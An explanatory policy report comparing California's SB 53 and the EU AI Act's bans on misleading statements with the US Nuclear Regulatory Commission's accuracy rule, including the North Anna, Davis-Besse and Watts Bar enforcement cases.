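# Bans on False and Misleading Statements in AI Laws, Compared with Nuclear Accuracy Rules

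## Why do safety regulators need a rule against false statements?

Governments that regulate dangerous technologies usually require companies to report on their own safety, and many punish companies whose reports are false. Some laws impose an accuracy duty, which requires a company to make the information it gives a regulator, or keeps for one, true and complete in what matters. Others impose a false-statement prohibition, which forbids false or misleading statements but does not require companies to say anything. American nuclear companies have had an accuracy duty for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants and materials, added the current version to its regulations in 1987. The rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most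 powerful AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have followed California, and the European Union's AI Act punishes companies that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Nuclear and AI regulators share a problem because the companies they regulate hold the evidence. A utility's engineers test the pumps, keep the maintenance records and hire the geologists who survey the site. NRC inspectors see only a fraction of what the plant's staff see, and much of what they examine is paperwork the utility wrote. The commissioners gave this as their reason for the 1987 rule. In the notice accompanying Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1987), the agency secretary's memorandum recording their vote, they called accurate and forthright communication from licensees essential to the agency's work.

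The information imbalance is probably larger in AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the leading developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. A state office that receives a summary of tests on an unreleased model cannot repeat them, because it has no copy of the model.

The obvious remedy, making companies disclose what they know, fails if they can lie without penalty. Suppose a law requires AI developers to publish the results of their safety tests and fines any that publish nothing. One developer's model has just given testers real help towards building a biological weapon. The company can publish that result and face delay and awkward questions from customers, stay silent and pay the fine, or publish a reassuring falsehood. If the falsehood carries no penalty, it lets the company avoid the fine,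 the delay and the questions. The disclosure duty has then made matters worse, because the public has a false report where it previously had none. Honest competitors also suffer, because their reports look alarming beside the false one.

Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry as a historical case. By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm. In 1954 the companies nevertheless paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet, and the companies lobbied against anything stronger. Their internal evidence came out largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues added that they were not ascribing the same motives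 to AI companies. The case is evidence that companies can be tempted to mislead the public, but it cannot show how an accuracy duty would have worked, because no law obliged the manufacturers to hand over their research.

Nuclear regulation offers a smaller example of the limits of such a duty. Companies send the NRC "topical reports", technical documents on one safety subject that the agency can use in licensing several plants. In 2019 remarks printed in the trade newsletter *RadWaste Monitor*, Lieberman, a former NRC official, objected that the agency barred only deliberate errors in these reports. In his view, this left companies with a moral but not a legal obligation to avoid careless errors.

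### The regulators and the companies they oversee

The NRC decides who may build and run a civil reactor in the United States, and who may possess most kinds of nuclear material. A licensee is a company or person that holds an NRC licence. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) sets out 10 CFR 50.9, which requires information from reactor licensees and applicants to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The NRC has a great deal of leverage to enforce this rule. Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, a vote by the agency's chairman, contains a draft enforcement policy. According to that draft, the NRC learns of violations through inspections, investigations, licensees' own reports and allegations that it substantiates. It may hold a licensee responsible for what contractors and vendors do, and in a serious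 case it can order a shutdown.

California has no licensing system for AI. SB 53 grew out of a failed attempt at heavier regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a state board for the most powerful models, and then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53 covers frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

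Each company writes its own framework. The law sets no particular standards for these documents and requires only that developers explain whether and how they manage the risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about the risks of using models inside the company. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reports that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The legislature said it aimed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information", in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

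Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to an emerging consensus on regulation through published safety frameworks. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. If that is right, California has to rely more on its ban on false statements than the NRC does on its accuracy rule, because the NRC also has inspectors.

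The EU AI Act applies in all member states and divides supervision by product. National authorities oversee most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. A firm selling recruitment software may answer to a national authority while the separate company that trained the underlying model answers to the Commission. The Act's most demanding tier for models starts by default at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law firm DWT's summary, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), notes that developers post California's reports on their websites, whereas European disclosures go directly to regulators.

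### Disclosure, accuracy, completeness and correction

Transparency covers at least four obligations, and a law can impose any of them without the others.

| Duty | A reactor | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: report a specified matter | The utility must report that a cooling pump failed. | The developer must publish the results of its tests for help with biological weapons. |
| Accuracy: make what you report true | If the utility reports that the pump passed its test, the pump must have passed. | If the developer reports that the model refused every dangerous request in a test, the model must have refused every one. |
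| Completeness: include the facts that matter | The utility must add that the pump failed the same test a week earlier. | The developer must add that testers got round the refusals by rewording their requests. |
| Correction: put right what proves wrong | A utility that finds a faulty gauge behind its March report must tell the regulator. | A developer that finds a software bug behind its published test result must amend the report. |

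A disclosure duty alone requires a company to cover certain subjects but doesn't specify what happens if it covers them badly. A company can satisfy an accuracy rule alone by saying nothing. Regulators who want usable information need both rules, and they also need to require completeness, because a company can mislead with true statements if it omits important facts.

Correction is the easiest to overlook. A statement may be true, or at least honest, when a company makes it and prove badly wrong three months later. A ban on false statements applies when the statement is made, but does not clearly require the company to correct it later. SB 53 has a small gap of this kind. A developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report, but is not required to. Correction matters a good deal for AI models because users keep finding abilities that the developer's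 tests missed.

### Materiality, omission and mental state

Regulators do not want to punish trivial errors such as a wrong postcode, so laws on false statements usually cover only material ones, meaning those important enough that they could influence the regulator or another person who relies on them. The standard American nuclear case is *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $32,500 penalty against the utility for seven material false statements about geological faults at North Anna, the Virginia site where it was seeking to build a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treated information as material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing his job.

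Nothing in that test requires that the error changed a decision or endangered anyone. In a separate proceeding the agency's appeal board had found the North Anna site stable and the plant safe to build there, and the penalty stood all the same. The test fits a licensing agency well, because its staff have a definite job and a definite decision to make. It is harder to apply where a developer posts a statement on a website and no official has to approve anything. (SB 53 also speaks of a "material risk", where the word describes the size of the danger and has nothing to do with the importance of a misstatement.)

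An omission leaves out a fact, which may or may not make what the company did say misleading. American securities law treats the two cases differently. In the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors argued that a company had broken an anti-fraud rule by not disclosing information that a different regulation required it to disclose. The Court held that the anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, so silence breaches it only when it makes an actual statement misleading. JD Supra's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* recounts the Court's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he tells his parents nothing, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them he had dessert, that is a half-truth.

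That ruling interprets one securities rule and does not settle how courts will read an AI statute, but it shows that the law can require disclosure and prohibit false statements without treating a failure to disclose as a false statement. The NRC took a broader view in the North Anna case. It counted silence on issues of major importance to licensing as a false statement, and its charges included the utility's failure to hand over reports by its own geology consultant.

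Mental state is what the speaker must have known or intended to be liable. Suppose a utility reports that a weld is sound when it is cracked. Under strict liability, the utility is liable because the report was false, even if its inspector was honest and careful. Under a negligence standard, it is liable if reasonable care would have found the crack. Under a knowledge standard, it is liable only if someone there knew of the crack. Recklessness, which the NRC calls "careless disregard", lies between negligence and knowledge. In North Anna, a strict-liability case, all parties agreed that the utility had believed its statements.

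Strict liability gives a company the best reason to check its statements, but it can also make people afraid to speak. Both arguments came up in 1987, when the NRC proposed to reserve the label "material false statement" for the worst cases while leaving honest errors open to penalties under the new rule. A few commenters wanted to keep applying the label to a broad range of errors, as an incentive to report fully. The commissioners answered, in the notice with Chilk's memorandum, that most people equate the phrase with lying and that fear of it might lead some to withhold information.

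The case for leniency is stronger in AI because the science of measurement is weaker. An engineer can usually establish whether a weld has a crack, but a developer that reports a model unable to assist with some dangerous task is making a judgement based on the tests it happened to run. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of a "lack of rigorous science" in AI evaluation. Even the strict nuclear rule allowed some room for judgement. The NRC cleared the North Anna utility on two charges about a consultant's opinion because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated with proper care. California's legislators went further, with a late amendment that exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Such an exception protects honest researchers, but it also gives a company with poor tests a possible defence.

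The nuclear accuracy duty lets a regulator act on a company's information without first redoing the company's work. Whether the AI provisions can do the same depends on more than their wording. Companies must also be required to disclose enough that a false statement would matter, and someone outside the company must have a fair chance of catching it.

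## What must a nuclear licensee tell the NRC, and when is it in breach?

The NRC's accuracy rule, 10 CFR 50.9, has two paragraphs. Paragraph (a) governs the quality of the information that a reactor company sends to the agency or keeps for it. Paragraph (b) requires the company to volunteer certain information. A company can breach paragraph (a) through an honest mistake, but it breaches paragraph (b) only if it withholds information it has already recognised as important.

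### Information sent to the NRC and records kept for it

Paragraph (a) binds applicants as well as licensees, so a utility owes the duty before it has permission to build. It covers everything a company provides to the NRC, whether in a licence application, a letter or a conversation with an inspector. In the notice attached to Chilk's 1987 memorandum, the commissioners claimed authority to require accurate communications on regulatory matters "regardless of their context".

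The paragraph also covers records that a statute, regulation, order or licence condition requires the company to keep. Suppose a plant's licence requires hourly fire patrols and a log of each patrol. If a guard sleeps through the night and then records the patrols as done, the company is in breach even if no inspector ever reads the log.

One commenter on the 1987 proposal predicted a "compliance nightmare", because licensees check only a small share of their files as carefully as the documents they submit. The commissioners replied that required records had always had to be accurate and that the rule did not require any new records. Paragraph (a) does not cover an engineer's rough notes, which no rule requires, unless the company gives them to the NRC.

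Another commenter worried about a strict reading of "complete". The commissioners explained that a reviewer may ask for more information only to understand what the company has already sent, so a request does not necessarily mean the company broke the rule. Information must be complete and accurate only "in all material respects", a phrase whose meaning comes from the North Anna case.

### Information the licensee has itself identified

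Under paragraph (b), a company that identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety, or for the common defence and security, must notify the head of the NRC's regional office within two working days. The paragraph does not apply where another rule already requires the report, and separate rules cover equipment defects and many kinds of plant event.

It also contains an important limit. Under the NRC's text, a licensee violates paragraph (b) "only if" it fails to report information that it "has identified" as significant. Suppose two utilities receive the same consultant's report, which suggests that the river beside their plants could flood higher than the designers assumed. At the first, the safety manager tells colleagues that this is a serious hazard, but nobody tells the NRC. At the second, nobody reads the report. Only the first utility has breached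 paragraph (b). The second may have broken some other rule about running a plant, but it never identified the information as significant.

This seems to favour companies that avoid looking for hazards, but the commissioners were responding to practical concerns. Commenters had complained that the proposal left "significant" undefined and that cautious licensees would overwhelm the agency with reports. The commissioners answered that a licensee can be expected to act on what it has recognised, whereas a duty to predict what the NRC would consider material would arguably be vague. They also planned to judge recognition from objective signs, so a company cannot escape the duty merely by denying that it recognised the information's significance. In the flood example, the manager's warning to colleagues would be good evidence of recognition. But paragraph (b) does not require a company to search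 for hazards, and the NRC has to rely on its other rules for that.

### Parallel rules for other licences

In 1987 the commissioners applied the duty to each type of licence by putting identical provisions into nine parts of the NRC's regulations. One of them, 10 CFR 30.9, applies the wording of 50.9 to holders of byproduct material, which includes many of the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. For individual reactor operators, the commissioners adopted only the rule's accuracy requirement and dropped a proposal that would have made operators personally report significant information.

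The NRC's 10 CFR 52.6 adapts the duty to a licensing route in which a company can get a site or standard reactor design approved separately from permission to build a particular plant. It therefore covers some companies that hold no licence, such as a designer that has applied for certification of a standard reactor. A vendor that only sends the NRC a topical report is neither a licensee nor such an applicant, which probably explains the gap that Lieberman, the former NRC official, complained about in 2019.

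### The North Anna decision

Most of paragraph (a) comes from the dispute over the geological faults at North Anna. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) made the disputed statements between 1968 and 1973, while seeking licences for the plant. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), an NRC licensing board found twelve material false statements and imposed the most severe penalties in its 13-year history. The commissioners reviewed the case in 1976, found seven false statements and cleared VEPCO on twelve other charges.

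Some of the charges concerned information that VEPCO had failed to disclose. It had withheld its consultant's reports and had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permits. VEPCO petitioned the Fourth Circuit, arguing that the commissioners had misread the Atomic Energy Act and lacked sufficient evidence. A local environmental coalition also petitioned the court because it thought the NRC had been too lenient. The court rejected both petitions in 1978.

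The Act allows the NRC to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application, and to impose civil penalties. The court agreed with the commissioners that VEPCO's honest belief in its statements was no defence, but it did consider intent when reviewing the penalty. It rejected the coalition's argument that $32,500 was so low as to be an abuse of discretion, because VEPCO had not meant to deceive anyone. Failing to disclose the fault could justify a civil penalty even though the Justice Department had recommended against prosecuting the company for it.

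The commissioners concluded that a serious omission could count as a false "statement" because the NRC needs "true and full information" to do its job. The court also accepted this reading, although it stretches the ordinary meaning of "statement". The judges relied on the NRC's particular task of protecting the public from nuclear hazards, so a court interpreting a similar phrase in another statute might not go as far.

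The court also upheld the NRC's test of materiality, under which information is material if a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider it. In 1987 the commissioners described the test slightly differently, as whether information has a "natural tendency or capability" to influence an agency decision-maker. Both versions are objective, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it thought a fact trivial or that the official who read its report would have ignored it.

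The coalition also feared that the commissioners' decision to clear VEPCO over its consultant's sincere opinion would stop the NRC from acting against any expert opinion. The judges disagreed because they saw no sign that the NRC would excuse an opinion the expert did not hold, or a false statement of fact that a company had disguised as an opinion.

### Why the NRC wrote a separate rule in 1987

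After North Anna the NRC brought a number of cases for material false statements, but the phrase was an awkward basis for a general accuracy duty. Read literally, the Act applies it only to statements in a licence application or in answer to a formal request for information. The NRC had been applying it more widely, and one commenter challenged its authority to do so. The commissioners cited the court's decision and their own long practice, but they also based the new rule on broader powers in the Act. Breach of any NRC regulation can lead to a civil penalty or the loss of a licence, so they could now punish an error without calling it a material false statement.

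The new rule also let the commissioners stop attaching the label to innocent errors, a practice they worried was discouraging open communication. They kept it for egregious cases and expected to use it rarely. Their main example was a written or sworn statement by someone who knew it was false or showed careless disregard for its accuracy. Commissioner Carr described careless disregard as "callous indifference" towards one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions.

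They declined to define the label more precisely. The Justice Department supported the decision because a civil definition might cause confusion in criminal prosecutions for false statements.

The commissioners said that the rule created no new obligations, and in one respect it narrowed companies' existing duties. In the North Anna case, they had required companies to report any information material to a licensing decision. Paragraph (b) replaced that duty with one to report only what the company has identified as significant. A company that leaves an important fact out of a report still breaches paragraph (a), because the report is incomplete. But if the company sends no report, the NRC must show either that another rule required one or that the company recognised the fact's significance.

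### How the NRC grades a breach

The NRC's Enforcement Policy guides its response to a breach. It is a policy statement, not a regulation, so the commissioners may depart from it in a particular case. The current edition took effect on 27 February 2026. Wright, then the agency's chairman, approved the draft with edits in 2025. The draft's section on inaccurate information has almost the same wording as the previous edition's, and the NRC (2026) did not list that section among the changes when it announced the revision.

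The NRC gives each breach a severity level, from I (the most serious) to IV. For inaccurate or incomplete information, the level depends mainly on what the NRC would probably have done if it had known the truth, and on the state of mind of the official responsible.

| What accurate information would probably have led the NRC to do | Error without deliberate falsehood or careless disregard | Deliberate falsehood or careless disregard by an official |
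|---|---|---|
| Order a halt to operations or take other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| Reconsider its position or make substantial further inquiries | Level III | Level II |

Suppose a utility reports that an emergency pump passed its test when the pump had failed. If the truth would have led the NRC to shut the reactor down, an honest error is a Level II violation and a lie is Level I. If the truth would only have prompted a substantial inquiry, an honest error is Level III and a lie is Level II. Level IV covers smaller matters, such as inaccurate performance data that hid a reactor's drop from green to white, the best and second-best of the NRC's four colour ratings.

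A fact is material if a reasonable official should consider it, but a violation reaches the higher severity levels only if the fact would probably have changed what the NRC did. Many errors can therefore breach the rule without leading to a serious sanction.

The policy is more lenient about speech than about documents because speakers have less time to check their facts. The NRC normally takes no enforcement action over an unsworn oral error unless the speaker showed at least careless disregard or was a company official giving significant information, such as a licensee's statements when asking the NRC not to enforce a requirement for a time. In 1987 the commissioners counted anyone from a first-line supervisor upwards as an official. The NRC also considers what the speaker should have known, whether there was time to check, how formal the conversation was and whether it was reasonable for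 the agency to rely on the answer. If the NRC sends the company a transcript or meeting summary containing the error and the company doesn't correct it, even an innocent mistake can lead to enforcement.

The NRC generally takes no action if a company finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it. After that point, the NRC normally takes some action even if the company corrects the error. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep checking what they have already sent.

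The NRC does not normally cite a company for information that was accurate when submitted but later proves wrong because of new evidence or better technology, provided that the company corrects it once the new information is available. Failure to correct an error is not normally a separate violation unless the company recognised that the information was significant. But it can lead the NRC to treat the original error more severely, especially if the company had clear opportunities to find the error.

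### From severity level to civil penalty

The NRC normally records a Level IV violation without issuing a formal notice of violation, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. For violations at Levels I to III, it issues a notice and may impose a civil penalty. Before deciding such a case, the NRC usually offers the company a conference or a chance to reply in writing.

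It then works through four questions:

1. Has the company had another escalated enforcement action in the past two years or the last two inspections, whichever period is longer? If it has not, and the present violation is at Level III and not wilful, the NRC skips the second question.
2. Does the company deserve credit for identifying the problem? It normally does if it found the problem before any harm resulted. If an inspector found it, the NRC considers whether the company should have done so earlier.
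3. Did the company correct the problem promptly and thoroughly?
4. Do the circumstances justify a higher or lower penalty than the earlier answers would produce?

A company that earns credit for both identifying and correcting the problem normally pays nothing. It pays the base penalty if it earns credit for only one, and twice the base penalty if it earns credit for neither. If the NRC skips the identification question, the company pays nothing if it corrected the problem well and the base penalty if it did not.

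The statutory maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation per day, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The maximum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the inflation data needed to calculate an increase. For power reactors, the draft policy sets the Level I base penalty by rounding the maximum down to the nearest $10,000, currently $370,000. Level II is 80% of that, or $296,000, and Level III is 50%, or $185,000. Hospitals and research reactors pay about a twentieth as much.

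Suppose the false report in the pump example is an honest mistake, treated as a Level III violation, and is the utility's first escalated case in years. If the utility corrects its records and fixes the cause promptly, it pays nothing. If it instead had another serious violation last year, an inspector found an error it should have caught, and it was slow to respond, the normal penalty is $370,000. Doubling a Level II penalty would give $592,000, but the statutory maximum limits it to $372,240.

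The NRC may also treat each day as a separate violation when a company knew of a violation at Level III or above, had a clear opportunity to correct it and failed to do so. A false record that a utility knowingly left in place for 30 days could in theory cost it over $11 million, although the agency's staff must consult the commissioners before proposing daily penalties. If a failure to correct information casts doubt on a company's basic trustworthiness, the commissioners may also modify, suspend or revoke its licence, which is probably a greater deterrent to a large utility than a single fine.

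A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.5, forbids individuals, including licensees' employees and contractors, from giving the NRC or a licensee information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC. The NRC can issue notices of violation and orders against the individuals themselves.

### Changes under Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance. The accuracy duty has changed little so far.

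The 2026 revision of the Enforcement Policy was largely a separate project. The NRC had invited public comments on it in December 2020, and its notice described the revision as a staff initiative to incorporate lessons learned. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the commissioners approved it on 18 November 2025. Most of the changes concern matters such as lost radioactive sources, the storage of spent fuel and misconduct by individuals. One change affects all penalties, including those for inaccurate information. The NRC now applies the penalty amounts in force when it assesses the penalty, rather than those in force when the violation occurred.

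The commissioners also told staff to bring them any further policy changes that result from the executive order. None had taken effect by late July 2026, when the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) still treated the February edition as the latest.

The wording of the regulations has also been stable. Neither the NRC's online copy of 50.9 in October 2025 nor the government's unofficial online edition of 30.9 in July 2026 listed any amendments after the original publication in 1987. In August 2026, 52.6 still required information to be complete and accurate in all material respects.

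More changes may follow. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed more than two dozen rulemakings under the order as of 1 September. None of their titles mentions the accuracy duty, but several of the rulemakings cover the regulations around it. The NRC's proposed rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, published in July, is just over 550 pages long, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC expects to finalize it in February 2027 and to issue another rule on reactor licensing and operational oversight the following month. Either rule could amend 50.9 directly.

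The overhaul could also narrow the duty without amending 50.9. Paragraph (a) covers only information a company provides and records it must keep, so the duty shrinks whenever the NRC drops a reporting or record-keeping requirement. Without a specific reporting rule, the agency would have to rely on paragraph (b), which would require the company to report a problem only if it had recognised the problem's significance.

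## How has the NRC enforced the duty?

The NRC seldom imposes large penalties for inaccurate information. Most of its recent cases have ended in a notice of violation or a settlement, without a fine, and federal prosecutors have obtained much larger sums than the NRC has. Both the NRC and prosecutors took action over Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio whose operator misled the NRC in 2001 while acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel.

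### What FirstEnergy told the NRC about Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FirstEnergy) ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the shore of Lake Erie. Water circulates through the reactor at about 2,000 pounds per square inch. The reactor vessel has a domed steel lid, called the head. The 69 nozzles through the head carry the machinery that moves the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes steel if it leaks.

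In the 1990s, nozzles at several plants of this type began to crack. Engineers predicted that a broken nozzle would shoot out of the head and leave a hole through which coolant could escape, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). In August 2001, the NRC sent the operators of such plants a bulletin asking what cracks they had found, how they had inspected the head and what they planned to do next. Any company that did not intend to inspect by 31 December 2001 had to justify running its reactor beyond that date.

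FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown it had scheduled for early 2002. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough, and the NRC eventually let the plant run until mid-February. In March workers found that coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle had corroded a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel of the reactor vessel head.

The NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), the notice of violation it later sent FirstEnergy, compared the company's answers with its own files.

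| What FirstEnergy wrote in 2001 | What the NRC found |
|---|---|
| The narrow gap above the head did not impede a proper visual inspection. | Company documents from 1994 and 1996 recorded that staff had limited access to the top of the head. |
| In reply to a question about obstacles to inspection, it listed none. | Heavy boric acid deposits had blocked access in 1998 and 2000. |
| The 2000 inspection found "some accumulation" of deposits. | Photographs and video from that inspection showed evidence of corrosion. |
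| Staff had seen no visible evidence of nozzle leakage. | The deposits were so thick that staff could not inspect every nozzle, so the company had no basis for the claim. |
| Staff inspected the head in May 1996, found no leakage and cleaned it. | They had not inspected every nozzle or cleaned the whole head. |

The second answer misled the NRC because FirstEnergy left out the most important fact when responding to a direct question. The fourth may have been literally true, since staff could not see leaks on nozzles that were hidden from view. The NRC treated both as breaches of 10 CFR 50.9.

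FirstEnergy had also kept false records. In April 2000 an engineer signed a work log stating that staff had cleaned the deposits from the head "without deviation", but they had cleaned only part of it. The company closed a related report by recording that an inspection had found no damage, although staff had inspected only the cleaned areas.

### The NRC's penalty

The NRC opened an investigation in April 2002, a few weeks after workers found the cavity. In August 2003, its investigators concluded that the violations were wilful, and the agency referred their report to the Justice Department. In April 2005, about three and a half years after the misleading letters, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, the largest single fine it had ever proposed, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005).

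Only a small part of that sum was for inaccurate information.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor with leaking coolant | $5,000,000 |
| False answers to the 2001 bulletin | $120,000 |
| False records of cleaning and inspection | $110,000 |
| Failing to find and correct the cause of the deposits | $110,000 |
| Failing to follow the plant's own procedure on boric acid | $110,000 |

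The two accuracy violations cost FirstEnergy $230,000, about 4% of the total. The NRC put both at Severity Level I, the most serious, because it would have ordered the plant to shut down if it had known about the leak. Because the NRC gave the company no credit for finding or correcting the problem, each penalty would normally have doubled. But the law capped penalties at $110,000 per violation per day, or $120,000 from November 2000, and the agency charged each accuracy violation for a single day.

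For the leak itself, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5 million. The reactor had run with leaking coolant from May 2000 to February 2002, and a penalty for every day would have come to about $75 million. The NRC explained that its penalties were meant to deter, not to punish, and that FirstEnergy had already lost a great deal of money during the long shutdown for repairs.

The 4% figure slightly understates the importance of the false answers, because the NRC said the answers had made the leak violation more serious. But the NRC also found two other breaches of 50.9 that were not wilful, one at Level III and one at Level IV, and imposed no fine for either.

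### The criminal cases

In January 2006 FirstEnergy signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which postpones prosecution as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million, including more than $23 million in fines and about $4.3 million for community projects such as restoring a wetland. The total was roughly 120 times the NRC's fine for the inaccurate information. According to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006), the company could not legally pass on this payment or the NRC's fine to its customers.

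Prosecutors also indicted two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook. A fourth man, the design engineer Prasoon Goyal, accepted a deferred prosecution agreement. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) described Siemaszko as the whistleblower in the case, which suggests that blame can be hard to assign inside a large organisation. In 2007 a jury convicted Geisen and acquitted Cook, and in 2008 another jury convicted Siemaszko. The judge sentenced both convicted men to probation.

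The NRC meanwhile pursued individuals under 10 CFR 50.5, its rule against deliberate misconduct. In April 2005 it banned Siemaszko from licensed nuclear work for five years for giving inaccurate information about cleaning and inspecting the head (NRC, 2005). It imposed the same ban on Geisen in January 2006. Both men contested the orders before the agency's licensing boards, panels of judges who hear such disputes.

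The criminal cases delayed the NRC's own hearings. A board put Siemaszko's hearing on hold until his prosecution was over (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*, 2006). In a separate decision, the commissioners at first let Geisen's hearing go ahead, reasoning that delay would harm him more than a hearing would harm the prosecution (NRC, 2006). They later postponed it to avoid conflicts with his prosecution, according to the NRC board that eventually heard him.

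Geisen then won before the NRC, although a jury had already convicted him. In August 2009 a majority of the board set aside his ban, and the NRC commissioners upheld that decision a year later. The two outcomes are compatible because the jury and the board applied different tests of his mental state. The jury could convict Geisen if he knew the statements were false or had deliberately avoided finding out, but the NRC's staff had to prove that he actually knew, and they did not persuade the majority.

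The NRC's ban took effect immediately, so Geisen had been under it for more than three and a half years when the board set it aside. He asked for over $250,000 in legal fees but was denied them. The board held that the law on recovering fees did not cover his kind of case and that, in any event, the staff had been "substantially justified" in bringing it, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011).

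Geisen's case shows why a company duty that does not depend on knowledge is useful in practice. The NRC could hold FirstEnergy in breach of 50.9 because its answers were materially wrong, without proving what any one engineer had known.

A similar prosecution preceded Davis-Besse. In 1999, subsidiaries of Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut, pleaded guilty to 25 federal felonies and agreed to pay $10 million. Some of the charges concerned false statements to the NRC about the training of applicants for reactor operator licences. Others concerned water pollution, so only part of the $10 million was for the false statements. Those statements were criminal whether or not any equipment failed. The NRC relies on a company's word that its candidates have completed their training.

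### Watts Bar

False information accounted for only a small part of the NRC's penalty at Davis-Besse, but for all of a later penalty at Watts Bar, a plant in Tennessee.

On 11 November 2015, operators at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, were heating a reactor after an outage. The system that normally removes excess coolant was out of service. Staff managing the outage wanted to continue anyway, and the shift manager told the operators to proceed. Water then rose uncontrollably in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates coolant pressure, until the operators brought another system into use. They left the episode out of the control room log.

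The NRC heard about possible problems later that month and began interviewing staff. On 18 December the shift manager gave its investigators an incomplete and inaccurate account of the decision to continue, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020). The investigators also interviewed several other employees about the same events, so they did not have to rely on his account.

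The NRC nevertheless took almost five years to act on it. In April 2016 it recorded two minor violations connected with the startup. It opened a formal investigation that August and finished it in May 2019, then reopened the two minor violations because they might deserve a stronger response. In November 2020 it proposed penalties of $903,471 for several violations. The NRC (2020) also cited two managers and a plant operator individually.

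The shift manager's interview accounted for $303,471 of the total penalty. The NRC raised that violation to Level II because a licensed senior operator had acted wilfully. It gave TVA no credit for identifying or correcting the problem, so the normal penalty was twice the base amount, or $480,000. The statutory maximum capped it at $303,471.

TVA disputed most of the case but not the accuracy violation. In July 2021 the NRC concluded that the staff involved in the other violations had not acted wilfully, and it withdrew the remaining $600,000 in penalties. It now rated two of the procedural failures as having very low safety significance. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) left the accuracy penalty unchanged, so TVA paid a penalty only for its false account of the startup.

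This case is the clearest example of the NRC protecting its access to accurate information for its own sake. The event had no actual safety consequences, but the agency said the missing log entries and false interview answers had significantly impeded its review.

The NRC had already proposed a $145,000 penalty against TVA in November 2019 because the company had repeatedly submitted incomplete and inaccurate information that was material to a licensing decision about the plant (NRC, 2019). An NRC inspection identified the problem, and TVA admitted a Level III violation.

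### Routine cases and settlements

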